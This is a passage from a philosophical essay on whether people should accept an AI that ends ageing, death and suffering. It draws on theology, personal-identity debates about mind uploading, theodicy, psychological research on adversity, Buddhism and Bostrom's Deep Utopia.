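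Kass suggests that evolution may have selected our lifespan because it was useful for raising the next generation. Even if it did, a lifespan that helped our ancestors leave descendants need not be the best one for the person living it. Kass also admits that he knows of no principle for deciding how many extra years would be reasonable.

People may instead fear the upheaval of a change, or its unknown risks. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to address these worries. Imagine that a pollutant is about to cut the human lifespan to 40 years, and that doctors keep it at 80 with a new treatment. Later the pollutant disappears, and people who stay on the treatment will live to 160. Anyone who would let them keep the treatment has reason to think it would have been worth introducing even without the pollutant. To answer the test, someone would need a better reason to withdraw the treatment than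 a vague sense that 80 years is enough, such as that children would otherwise have no room.

These tests are most convincing for changes of degree. They make it hard to defend a maximum lifespan of 80 years, or of 800. They do not show that people should want to be unable to die, because a life with no end differs from a very long one in more than length. Scheffler can pass the reversal test quite easily, because his view requires human life to have some limit, which need not be 80 years.

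### Why Christians can hope for eternal life and refuse an endless one

Christians might seem badly placed to object to any of this, since they hope to live forever. Pope Benedict XVI discussed this difficulty in the encyclical *Spe Salvi* (2007), noting that many people find eternal life unattractive because they imagine this life going on and on, which would eventually be monotonous and unbearable. He wrote that we don't want to die, and those who love us want it even less, yet we don't want to go on like this indefinitely either. He quoted St Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, who said at his brother's funeral that God had given death as a remedy for a life made wretched by sin, and that immortality without grace would be a burden.

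Benedict described eternal life as a single moment of complete fulfilment rather than an endless series of days. He compared it to plunging into an ocean of infinite love, in which before and after no longer exist. Boredom takes time, so Williams's argument does not obviously apply to such a state. But a person might not be able to do or want anything without a before and after, and Benedict admitted that we can barely imagine such a moment.

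Part of the pope's case rests on the same uncertain prediction Williams made, that endless earthly life would become monotonous. But he also held that earthly life, however long and pleasant, cannot give us what we most deeply want. Kass reaches much the same conclusion with a different argument, that people long for wholeness and wisdom more than for deathlessness. A person can agree with both men and still want another thousand years, just as she can enjoy a good dinner that does not satisfy her deepest longings. The danger is that she might forget those longings during that time, though this is hardly inevitable.

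So a Christian has no strong reason to refuse agelessness, which would only postpone her death. Invulnerability would be far worse, because it would keep her from the life she hopes for until Christ returned. Optional death poses a different problem for Catholics, since their Church forbids suicide. It does allow patients to refuse burdensome or disproportionate treatment, but if a system kept people alive without cost or discomfort, they might have no burdensome treatment to refuse.

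## Would the person who is saved from death still be the same person?

People who hope to live for a thousand years assume that they will still be the same person at the end. Whether they are right depends partly on how the AI saves them. It could repair the body by clearing away damage and replacing worn-out cells, as the body already does for itself until it can no longer keep up. It could copy the mind into a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the method that many expect to come first, in which technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record its neurons and their connections, and load the record into a simulation. Or the AI could edit the mind by changing a person's genes or brain circuits so that she no longer suffers, which would end suffering but not death.

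Copying or editing a person might end that person without anyone noticing. Asking the survivor is a poor test, because a copy of a woman would say the procedure had gone well whether or not it was her, and an edited woman would be content and might well deny that she had lost anything.

"The same person" can also mean either someone exactly alike or the very same individual. Philosophers call these qualitative and numerical identity. Identical twins may be exactly alike, but they are two people, and if one dies, the other's survival does not save her. A person can also change almost beyond recognition and remain one person. Friends of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848, said that he was "no longer Gage", but they did not think he had died. Most people who want to escape death want the survivor to be numerically identical to them, though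 some philosophers think they should want something else.

### Souls, animals and memories

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne believes that a person is essentially an immaterial soul. He imagines a surgeon who will move each half of your brain into a different body, then torture one of the resulting people and reward the other. You choose which one is rewarded. Swinburne points out that you could know where every piece of brain and every memory will go and still not know which person will be you. He concludes that identity is a fact beyond these, which depends on where your soul goes.

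On this view, repairing the body gives no reason to think the soul has left, and editing the mind changes what the soul feels without making it a different soul. It is much more doubtful that a copy would have the same soul, because an engineer can move information but not a soul. One obvious objection is that if souls leave no trace in memory or behaviour, yours might have swapped places with someone else's last night. Swinburne replies that a continuing brain and continuing memories are good evidence of a continuing soul. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary life, but it helps less with a copy, which has the memories but not the brain.

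Aquinas's account of the soul as the form of a living body is easier to apply. Repair threatens a person's identity no more than eating does, since the same soul goes on organising new matter. Editing might weaken some of the soul's powers, but Aquinas distinguished the soul from its powers, so the person would remain. A computer is not a living human body, so a human soul could not be its form, and on this account the woman whose brain the technicians sliced up has died.

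Catholic theologians have recently applied this view to new technology. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published in 2026 with Leo XIV's approval, describes the immortal soul as what unifies and organises matter into a living body (paragraph 62). The commission holds that the body is essential to a person's identity and that the Bible excludes a dualism of mind and body (134). It therefore objects to treating self-awareness as information that people could transfer to something more durable than flesh (46). It welcomes medical progress but is wary of the dream of remodelling the body until nobody feels pain, ages or dies (47).

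The International Theological Commission sometimes uses "identity" to mean what stays the same in a person over time (107), but more often to mean something that people receive as a gift and then shape through their choices and relationships. When it calls disability an inescapable element of a disabled person's identity (118), it can hardly mean that a cure would kill that person. It mostly worries that people who redesign themselves will fail at the task of becoming who they are, which may be a serious failure but is different from dying.

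Eric Olson reaches similar verdicts without appealing to a soul, because he thinks that each of us is an animal. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) argues that anyone who denies this must also deny that human animals exist, that they can think, or that we are the thinking things located where we are. None of these options is attractive. If the animal in your chair is thinking and you are not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair. An animal survives repair and any edit that leaves it alive, even one that erases its memory. It does not survive having its brain sliced up, and a simulation is not an animal. If Olson is right, the loss in copying is constitutive, so a better scanner would not prevent it.

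Many people resist this conclusion because of another case. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber imagines surgeons who remove and destroy every part of your body except your brain, which keeps working normally. Your mental life would continue, and it seems hard to deny that you would still exist.

That intuition supports John Locke's 1694 argument that personal identity consists in consciousness rather than in any substance, material or immaterial. Locke thought that if a prince's consciousness of his past life entered a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince. If this makes identity depend on what a person can remember, even someone kept alive by repair might become a different person, because a man of nine hundred who had forgotten his first century would not be the person who lived it. Locke's modern followers avoid this problem by requiring only a chain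 in which each day's memories, intentions and character depend causally on those of the day before.

Repair preserves the chain. An edit that removed a soldier's nightmares would break only a few links, while one that removed his whole past would break most of them. Copying preserves the chain if a computer can be conscious and it does not matter what carries the information. Weber notes that the most widely held version of the view requires the same brain throughout, which would rule out surviving through a scan.

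In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit drew the more radical conclusion that we should care about psychological connection itself, whatever causes it, and that identity seems important only because the two usually go together. For Parfit, a copy is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the person who wakes up is strictly someone else. Repair and editing are good to the extent that they leave the connections strong. Drastic edits would weaken them, and so would a very long life, which is close to Williams's point about changed character.

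*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's reasoning to argue that people who hope to upload themselves rely on two incompatible views of identity. Their reason for wanting to survive makes sense only if identity is a further fact of the kind Swinburne describes, but their reason for thinking that uploading works requires identity to be just a pattern. Transhumanists can escape this dilemma by wanting only what Parfit thought mattered, which is for someone in the future to have their memories and carry on their plans, though most people mean much more than that by living forever.

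### If the original wakes up too

Suppose the scanner no longer harms the brain. In Chalmers's example, scanning Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave. Now suppose that BioDave is dying of cancer. He can telephone DigiDave, who remembers the same childhood and may live for centuries, but it would be wrong to tell BioDave that the machine has saved him from death.

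If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. A scan that destroys the brain produces the same copy and kills BioDave in the process. This is a powerful argument that Dave dies in such a scan, even if the copy is happy.

Someone who believes that copying is survival could say both are Dave. But two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so BioDave would have to be DigiDave, and he can't be, because one can die while the other lives. Another answer is that Dave is whichever being continues him most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave no longer exists. This makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

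A third answer is that people survive only when they have exactly one successor. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, shows how odd this is. On this view, if Martians secretly scanned his brain and made a copy, he would stop existing halfway through a sentence, and a new person with his memories would finish it without anybody noticing. Olson also imagines two societies with the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring Wittgenstein himself back to life, while the British want only a replica, because they think he has suffered enough for philosophy. There seems to be nothing the two societies could do differently to get these different results.

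Chalmers thinks the best reply is Parfit's, that Dave is related to both beings in the way that matters, even if he is identical to neither. This reply is coherent, but anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that the copy is literally Dave, and that claim made copying look like a way to end death.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers argues more convincingly for a slower method. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the Dave of month 100, who has no biological brain left, is the original Dave. Anyone who thinks one of the steps kills him has to say which, and Chalmers can divide that step into smaller ones until they have to claim that replacing a single neuron is fatal.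 A critic could say that Dave dies gradually, just as a heap of sand can disappear although no single grain makes the difference. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too.

He also argues that Dave would stay conscious. If consciousness vanished suddenly, one tiny component would determine whether Dave was conscious. If it faded, he might lose his experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Patients with Anton syndrome can be that mistaken, since they are blind but say they can see. But they bump into furniture, and brain damage explains their error, whereas Dave would function perfectly.

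However, the surgeons chose each circuit because it produces the same behaviour as the old tissue, so Dave would say that he was conscious even if he were not. Chalmers expects that most people would accept gradual uploading once their friends and relatives had gone through it. He may be right, but they would be relying on testimony that uploaded people would give whether or not they were conscious.

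Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours or minutes. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which closely resembles making a copy. Weber replies that speed matters because it changes what causes what. A ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces its planks one at a time, but not if he burns it and builds another. When replacement is slow, the old parts work alongside the new ones and incorporate them.

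Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units, 97 parts are established if one is replaced per unit, 85 if five are, and 70 if ten are. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are established. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to believe we could survive gradual replacement but not a scan. He admits there may be no sharp line between the two, and a borderline case of one's own survival is much harder to accept than a borderline case of a heap.

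Even if we are animals, as Olson argues, a person could survive having their brain replaced with silicon as long as the rest of their body stayed alive. But they would die if the AI then moved their mind elsewhere and discarded the body. An AI that repaired brains for thousands of years might eventually replace most of their parts, so repair and gradual replacement may be hard to tell apart.

### Choosing when the accounts disagree

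Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,016 of them answered a question about whether such a replacement is survival or death. About 54% accepted or leaned towards death, 27% towards survival, and 19% gave some other answer. The question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual or sudden, a difference that Chalmers and Weber think could matter.

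In the same survey, 44% favoured a psychological view of identity, 19% a biological view and 15% a further-fact view. Even if everyone in the last two groups thought uploading was death, some other philosophers must have thought so too, perhaps because they believe survival requires the same brain or doubt that a computer can be conscious. A poll cannot show who is right, but this one is a reason not to be certain that copying is safe.

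| What a person is, or what matters | Repairing the body | Copying the mind | Editing out suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immaterial soul (Swinburne) | Survival | Doubtful | Survival |
| A body with a soul as its form (Aquinas) | Survival | Death | Survival |
| A living animal (Olson) | Survival | Death | Survival |
| A chain of memory and character (Locke's followers) | Survival | Survival on some versions, death on others | Survival, unless the edit breaks the chain |
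| Psychological connection, not identity (Parfit) | Good while the connections last | About as good as survival | Good if the connections stay strong |

Anyone who can have her body repaired has little reason to risk a copy. The choice is harder if repair is unavailable. A woman with a week to live would lose at most a week by having a destructive scan, so even a small chance of survival might be worth taking. Suppose instead that she is healthy and has forty years left, that her copy would run for a thousand years, and that she thinks there is a one in four chance that the copy would be her. The scan would then give her an average of 250 years, and she would gain years on average at any chance above 4%. But she could reasonably refuse to stake forty good years on a bet whose outcome nobody would ever learn. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but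 says that he would still hesitate to have one, though he would be happy to have the gradual kind.

Her choice also depends on what she wants to live for. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* argues that a copy preserves the type of person but not the token, just as a reprint preserves a novel but not the original volume, and that preserving the type may be worth losing the token. A novelist who mainly wants her book finished could leave it to her copy. But a mother who wants to see her daughter grow up will do so only if the copy is really her. If she mainly wants her daughter to have a mother, the copy might be enough, though this treats the mother as replaceable, which her daughter might not accept.

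Survival is too low a standard for judging edits to a person. Olson would say that a woman had survived even if the system erased all her memories and everything she cared about, but she would still have good reason to refuse the edit. Relief from misery need not involve such a loss. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes a patient who felt that she was not herself when she stopped taking the drug. Pearce's preferred edits would take effect before birth, so they would not replace anybody's existing character. Adults could accept changes in small steps and decide after each one whether to continue, though an edit that also made them easier to please would make their later consent less reassuring.

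A person may reasonably choose for herself to gamble on surviving as a copy. A system that replaced everybody with copies would take that gamble for the whole species, and if the copies were not conscious, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

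## Do people need suffering in order to love and to become good?

On most accounts of what a person is, a woman would survive an edit that removed her capacity to suffer, but she might be worse off. Many religious writers, and some secular ones, believe that people become good and learn to love partly through suffering. They fear that abolishing it would produce contented people with little character.

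### The world as a school

In a letter to his brother George in April 1819, reprinted in *World of Pains and Troubles* (2013), the poet John Keats argued that people need suffering to become souls. Their brother Tom had died of tuberculosis the previous December, and Keats had nursed him. Keats disliked the phrase "vale of tears" for a world from which God will one day rescue us, and suggested "The vale of Soul-making" instead. He thought people begin as intelligences, pure sparks of God with no identity of their own. Each becomes a soul when it is "personally itself", which happens only if a heart has to feel and suffer in a world like ours. He compared the world to a school, the heart to a child's first reading book and the soul to a child who has learned to read.

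Keats believes in this passage that souls are immortal, but by "soul" he means something close to what makes a person irreplaceable. His claim that suffering creates it is doubtful, because people also differ in what they enjoy and whom they love, and severe pain can make them more alike. A poet and a banker with bad toothaches will both think mostly about the pain.

The British philosopher John Hick turned soul-making into a theodicy, which is a defence of God's goodness in the face of evil. He followed Irenaeus, a second-century bishop who taught that God made human beings immature and meant them to grow into his likeness. In *The Problem of Evil* (1963), Hick imagines a "hedonistic paradise" from which God has excluded all pain. A murderer's knife turns to paper, and a climber who falls floats to the ground. Nobody has to work, and nobody needs help. Hick concludes that courage would have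 no point there and that people could not even form the ideas of generosity and kindness. He allows that this world might be excellent for pleasure, but calls it "the worst of all possible worlds" for making souls.

Some of these losses depend on the miracles in Hick's paradise. The laws of nature there would have to change from moment to moment, so nobody could do science. An AI would use medicine and engineering under the laws we already have, and carelessness could still have bad results, such as a ruined dinner. Not every virtue on Hick's list requires somebody to suffer. A man can be generous to a friend who lacks nothing by giving up his evening to hear her practise a speech, and he can wrong her by lying about what he thought of it.

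Compassion is a harder case because it is a response to suffering, so ending suffering would necessarily mean losing the opportunity to exercise compassion. But compassion, like a firefighter's courage, responds to something people would rather not have. A nurse who hoped her patients would stay ill so that she could keep caring for them would not be compassionate.

According to EBSCO's summary, *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick*, Hick also claimed in his 1966 book *Evil and the God of Love* that someone who becomes good by facing and eventually mastering temptations is good in a richer and more valuable sense than someone whom God created good. If he was right, virtues that an AI installed in people would be worth less than those they developed by mastering temptation.

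Suppose one man has always been gentle, while his brother has mastered a violent temper. We may admire the brother more for this achievement, but that doesn't make him the better man. Aristotle would have thought the gentle man better, since he ranked people who enjoy acting well higher than those who have to overcome a desire to act badly. Most parents would also rather raise a gentle child than a violent one who might reform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* raises the difficulty, for believers in particular, that God did not acquire his own virtues through struggle. Aquinas held that God gives people charity, the highest of the virtues, because they could not acquire it by practice.

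Hick's worry about freedom is more persuasive. He argues that if God had made people certain to act rightly, they would be like a patient carrying out a hypnotist's suggestions, who feels free but is not free in relation to the hypnotist. An AI that guaranteed good behaviour would be in the hypnotist's position. But parents also try to make their children kind, and this does not take away the children's freedom, because they can still choose to be cruel. A system that gave people a warmer temperament and left their choices open would be more like a parent, though far more powerful.

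Leo XIV is more cautious than Hick. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that human beings often flourish through their limits rather than in spite of them (paragraph 118), and that these limits leave room for compassion, generosity and the worship of God (119). His examples of human greatness include Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, Picasso's *Guernica* and the film *Schindler's List* (122). Picasso and Spielberg were responding to atrocities, but nobody thinks the painting made the bombing of Guernica worthwhile, and the Pope does not suggest it did. He also regards the grace that makes people more than human as God's gift (127–128), which gives Christians a further reason to doubt that goodness must be won through hardship to be valuable.

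### Suffering that makes nobody better

Soul-making is most plausible for moderate hardships, such as a failed exam or a long convalescence. The American philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams thought that standard defences of God failed against what she called horrendous evils, which are so bad that anyone who suffers or commits them has reason to doubt that their life can be a great good to them on the whole. Her examples, some of which are quoted in Secular Frontier's *Marilyn McCord Adams on Horrendous Evils* (2014), include slow death by starvation and having to choose which of one's children terrorists will kill. It would be grotesque to tell a parent forced to make that choice that it was an opportunity for growth.

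Adams thought that God could still make such a life good by including the horror in the person's relationship with him, perhaps as a way of sharing in Christ's suffering. But the hope that God can redeem horrors gives nobody a reason to allow them, and an AI that prevented them would be doing what any decent person would do.

Infants who die cannot develop their characters. Richard Swinburne suggests that being of use is a good for such victims, because their suffering gives other people the opportunity to respond well. Critics object that a good God would permit someone's suffering only if it benefited that person. The objection seems at least as strong against people who could end infant deaths and chose not to, because they would be using dying children to improve everyone else's character.

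Hick accepted that suffering often fails to make people better. He wrote that it sometimes leads to resentment, fear and the "disintegration of character", and he concluded that soul-making must continue after death if it is to succeed more than partially. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), an extract from his book, he argues that an endless life with God would be an infinite good that would justify any finite suffering on the way to it. He also thought that suffering must seem pointless to arouse deep compassion, since we would feel less sorry for people whose pain was clearly deserved or good for them.

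A secular opponent of the bargain can't use the first of these replies, because it requires an afterlife. It also raises problems for believers, because if souls can mature in the next world, God might have started them there. Davies (1976) adds a Christian objection in *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy*. Hick needs everyone to reach God in the end, since otherwise some suffering would have been for nothing, but he also says people must accept God freely. If they are free, some might always refuse. If God can save those people anyway, he could have saved everyone that way, and the hardship was unnecessary.

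In *God and the Problem of Evil*, Earp (2024) accepts that a world without evil might be bad for our characters, but argues that this cannot justify the amount or kind of evil that exists. He compares three ways a mother could set up a playroom. She could cover everything with cushions and supply endless ice cream and films. She could leave out a ball and bat, which the children might use to play or to hit each other. Or she could occasionally poison their food, so that one of them became very ill or died. Earp says that Hick is right to reject the first room, but that a world with cancer and earthquakes resembles the third.

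The playroom with the bat is also an objection to the bargain, since a system that ended all suffering would have to take the bat away or make it harmless. So Earp's argument supports ending disease and disaster more clearly than it supports ending every hurt people can cause one another. Anyone convinced by it should want a more limited utopia than the one on offer, though still one far beyond what medicine can achieve today.

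The Catholic Church does not believe that doctors damage their patients by relieving suffering, though this might seem to follow if suffering forms souls. In the *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández*, which presented the encyclical, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office says that our gratitude for the medical care new technologies offer is "beyond question". But he objects to treating the removal of every limit as the ultimate ideal.

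It is hard to approve of each cure and still object to ending all suffering, because ending it might consist of one cure after another. The Pope could say that people need some minimum amount of suffering, but then at some point it would be wrong to cure the next patient, and no doctor could explain why that patient had to be the one to stay ill. He has a better answer if the kind of suffering matters rather than the amount, because doctors could then cure every cancer without ending the grief of people who love one another.

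### Does hardship improve people?

Psychologists have studied whether people grow through adversity. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Cohen Silver followed 2,398 people from a national American panel for several years. They asked how often each person had experienced any of 37 kinds of bad event, such as serious illness, bereavement and violence. People who had been through some adversity reported less distress and more satisfaction with life than people who had been through either a great deal or none. They also seemed to cope better with recent misfortunes.

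This evidence links moderate adversity to resilience, but it is correlational. The few adults who report no adversity may be unusual in other ways, or may have forgotten it. The researchers also measured well-being rather than virtue. And resilience is mainly useful to people who will face more misfortune, so it would be of little use in a world without suffering.

Many survivors of trauma say that it made them better people, with closer relationships or a deeper sense of what matters. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth. Most studies of it ask survivors how much they have changed, which requires them to remember accurately what they were like before. Patricia Frazier and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (2009) by questioning a large group of students twice, about two months apart, about their relationships,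 sense of meaning, gratitude, religious commitment and satisfaction with life. Between the two surveys, 122 of them experienced a trauma. The growth these students reported was largely unrelated to the changes in their answers. Those who reported the most growth also tended to have become more distressed, which suggests that believing one has grown is partly a way of coping.

In *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (2019), Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann reviewed more than a hundred studies that followed people over time, with over 98,000 participants. They found some increases in self-esteem, mastery and the quality of relationships after bad events, similar increases after good ones, and no general evidence that bad events led to more growth. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who had not been through the event changed about as much, so it is not clear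 that the events caused the growth.

Studies link hardship to both more and less compassion. *Suffering and Compassion* (Daniel Lim and David DeSteno, 2016) found that people who had been through more severe adversity tended to report more compassion and were more willing to help others. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren, 2015) found that experiencing a particular hardship can make people harsher towards someone who fails to endure it. In one of its studies, people who had already jumped into the icy water of Lake Michigan felt less compassion for a man who backed out than people who had yet to jump did.

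So suffering sometimes helps people become better, but the evidence does not show that they need it. Nobody has studied people who grew up in a world without suffering. Even the participants in these studies who had suffered least had parents who had suffered, and had read about suffering in novels.

### Is grief a part of love?

In paragraph 120 of the encyclical, Leo XIV makes the stronger claim that to end suffering entirely, we would have to extinguish love, and desire with it. Fernández explains that people who love always suffer. If that follows from what love is, ending all suffering necessarily means losing love.

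Love probably requires the capacity to grieve, but it does not require actual grief. Loving someone includes caring how things go for them, and a father who learned that his daughter was in agony and felt no worse for it would hardly love her. But a husband and wife who die in the same instant never mourn each other, and nobody would conclude that they had not been in love.

This matters because an AI could end suffering in two ways. The first is to remove causes such as disease and death, and leave people able to grieve if anything went wrong. The argument from the nature of love is no objection to that. But it would not end all suffering, because people would still quarrel and fall in love with someone who did not love them back. To prevent that, the AI would have to use the second way, which is to control whom people love or alter their minds so that rejection no longer hurts. The Pope's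 warning applies most strongly to this second way.

The claim about desire is weaker. People who want something usually do not have it yet, but a hungry woman on her way to a good dinner is not suffering. Desire hurts when it is desperate or hopeless, and an AI could remove those desires while leaving the rest.

Christians also believe in a place where people love without suffering. The Book of Revelation promises that God will wipe away every tear and end mourning and pain. Many theologians have also held that God loves us but cannot suffer. If these beliefs are true, love without suffering is possible, and the Pope can only mean that it is impossible for human beings as they are in this life.

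In *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* (2009), Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe explain how people might reach such a state. They argue that people in heaven can be free even though they can no longer sin. On their view, people form their characters by their own choices on earth, and in heaven those characters are so good that sin no longer tempts them. A devoted mother is similarly unable to sell her baby, but we still think of her as free. People in heaven can still choose between good actions, and in a later essay Pawl and Timpe argue that people there can also keep growing in virtue.

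This account lets a Christian believe that heaven is painless and still defend the value of suffering on earth. It also suggests that under the bargain, adults who had already formed their characters might be quite safe without suffering, but their children would be at risk because they would never have had to make a difficult choice. But many Christians believe that babies who die go to heaven. These babies never struggled with anything, so either God gives them good characters or they can develop them without suffering. Both possibilities count against the claim that people must suffer before they can love.

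### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce's "gradients of bliss" would alter people's minds as well as their circumstances, so that their worst moods were better than our good ones. On a mood scale from minus ten to plus ten, a woman today might fall from three to minus eight when her son dies, while a woman with the mind Pearce describes might fall from nine to four. She would notice the loss and talk about her son for years, but she would never be in anguish.

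Many people will feel that Pearce's woman did not love her son. In our world, we are right to be suspicious of a mother who feels cheerful at her child's funeral, because she would probably be indifferent to him. But our suspicion depends on knowing how people's feelings normally work. Someone from Lagos may put on a coat in weather that a Norwegian finds warm, and neither is wrong about the temperature. If a fall of five points was the largest that Pearce's woman ever experienced, it might show as much love as our despair does.

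A critic can reply that anguish may be the fitting response to a child's death, and that someone who felt only a little less joy would be failing to see how terrible it was. This central disagreement is hard to settle, but one approach is to ask what people want for those who will survive them. Most mothers would want their sons to miss them, and some might be hurt to think that their sons would feel fine. But very few would want their sons to suffer as much as possible, or would think that love required it. So love seems to require that the loss matter a good deal, and Pearce's gradients could allow for that if the drop in joy was deep enough and lasted.

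Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, is a well-documented example of someone who lives somewhat as Pearce hopes we all might. At 66, she had a hand operation that is normally very painful, and told her surprised anaesthetist that it did not hurt. A year earlier, doctors had found severe damage in her hip that she had not felt. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019 that the cause was genetic. Cameron lacks a small piece of DNA beside a gene called FAAH, and carries a common variant that makes the gene itself less active. FAAH normally helps the body break down anandamide, a substance that acts somewhat like cannabis, and Cameron's blood contains unusually high levels of it. FAAH is one of the genes Pearce would like to edit.

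Cameron got the lowest possible score on a standard anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent traffic accident. She married and raised children. Nothing in the report suggests that she is cold or indifferent, which is some evidence against the view that people who feel little pain or fear cannot love. But her case cannot show what a whole society of people like her would be like, since she still lives among people who suffer and can tell her about it. The researchers also did not test how she grieves.

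Her condition has drawbacks. She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh, and she tends to forget words and mislay her keys. People who feel no pain at all run much greater risks. In 2006, geneticists studying families in northern Pakistan described a boy who had performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and had died after jumping off a roof, shortly before his fourteenth birthday. Pain protects the body by causing people to notice and avoid injury, so people could do without it if a system reliably warned them in some other way.

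### Could a machine supply what the Buddha taught?

Buddhists have aimed to end suffering for some 2,500 years, so they might seem likely to support the bargain. In the early texts, the Buddha teaches that suffering arises from craving and ends when craving ends. The path he teaches to that end combines ethical conduct, meditation and insight, including the insight that everything we cling to is impermanent. He compares an untrained person in pain to a man hit by two arrows, the first being the bodily pain and the second his distress about it. A trained person feels the bodily pain without the distress.

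The Buddha agrees with the Pope that ordinary love brings suffering. In one discourse, he tells a man whose only son has died that grief and despair come from those who are dear to us, and the man leaves in disgust. But the Buddha thinks people can have both love and peace. He teaches them to develop goodwill towards all beings, compassion for those who suffer and joy in other people's happiness, all without clinging.

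A small study of brief exercises suggests that caring about someone's pain doesn't always require sharing it. Olga Klimecki and colleagues (2014) trained a group of women to share the feelings of people in distressing films, which made them feel worse. When the same women then practised compassion by wishing the sufferers well, their negative feelings fell back and their positive ones increased.

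A machine that satisfied everybody's desires would not end suffering in the Buddha's sense. Buddhist tradition describes gods who live immensely long lives of pleasure, but it regards a human birth as more fortunate because the gods are too comfortable to see any need for awakening. When their good karma runs out, they die and are born somewhere worse. The descendants Pearce imagines might be in a similar position if they still clung to their pleasures, although those pleasures might never run out.

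The AI could instead try to remove craving itself by editing the brain. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings, suggests that this would fail, since it says that nobody can purify another and that Buddhas only show the way. An edit that stopped someone's craving without helping her understand it would bring calm but no insight. But insight may still have an outside cause. A woman who gets glasses from an optician still sees the world for herself. If an edit similarly let someone see truthfully how her own desires arise and pass away, a Buddhist might accept it as a kind of help.

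Pure Land Buddhists already call on the Buddha Amitabha for help. He has vowed to bring people after death to a land without suffering, where conditions are ideal for reaching awakening. Hick thought a painless paradise would be the worst possible place to make souls, but Pure Land Buddhists think it would be one of the best, provided somebody is there to teach.

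## Would life have meaning if nothing depended on human effort?

In the Pure Land nobody suffers, but people still have the important task of reaching awakening. People living under the bargain might have nothing important left to do, because a machine that had ended disease and want could presumably take over everything else too. Even if they were healthy, safe and kind, they might wonder what the point of their lives was.

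In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether life would have meaning in a "solved world", where superintelligent machines are safe and well governed and no practical purpose requires human effort. He compares us to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and may never have thought about what to do with it.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains its distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that machines do nearly all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy sport, art, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy means that hobbies lose their practical point too. Nanobots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could write a new language into their brains without lessons. Calum Chace, reviewing the same book, adds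 shopping, gardening and collecting antiques to the list, as well as parenting, because robots might be better at it.

Amodei's remark that most people are not the best in the world at anything does not solve this problem. A slow runner still gets fitter by running, even if many people are faster, but under deep redundancy running would make her no fitter than staying in bed.

But deep redundancy removes only the reasons that lie in an activity's results. Someone who runs because she loves running would still have her reason. Some results also depend on who brings them about. A man who has insulted his brother cannot have a machine apologise for him, however well worded the apology, because his brother wants it to come from him.

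The value of parenting may depend partly on who does it. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might leave even child-rearing to robots, which would never lose their patience. Lederman replies that the help people give one another in small matters might be worth more than the machine's better performance. That seems right, since a girl can want her father to read to her even if a robot would read better. Human effort would become completely unnecessary only if people stopped caring who did things for them. Very good artificial companions might cause that loss, but it wouldn't follow just from machines doing things better.

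Bostrom is optimistic about deep utopia. He argues that even if lives there had less meaning, immense pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty" might make up for it, especially if people had enhanced minds to appreciate them. He also thinks an AI could set people engaging challenges, which he calls artificial purpose.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, arranges Bostrom's suggestions by how demanding a person is. People who object only to a life of drugged bliss could spend their time appreciating great art. People who also want to risk failure could climb mountains or play sports. Anyone who insists on making a difference could find a friend who pledges to be sad unless they reach the summit of Everest. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and the pledge does seem to create a problem just so that someone can solve it. The strictest people could turn to ritual,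 since no robot can fast for a Jew on Yom Kippur, or to honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. These last examples are better, because the grandmother's wish, for instance, wasn't invented to give her descendants something to do.

### What would make an idle life meaningful?

A woman living under the bargain might get up late, drink tea, walk her dog, read Jane Austen and spend the evening laughing with friends. She would be happy, and if she did none of this, the machines would still do whatever needed doing. Philosophers disagree about whether her life would have meaning.

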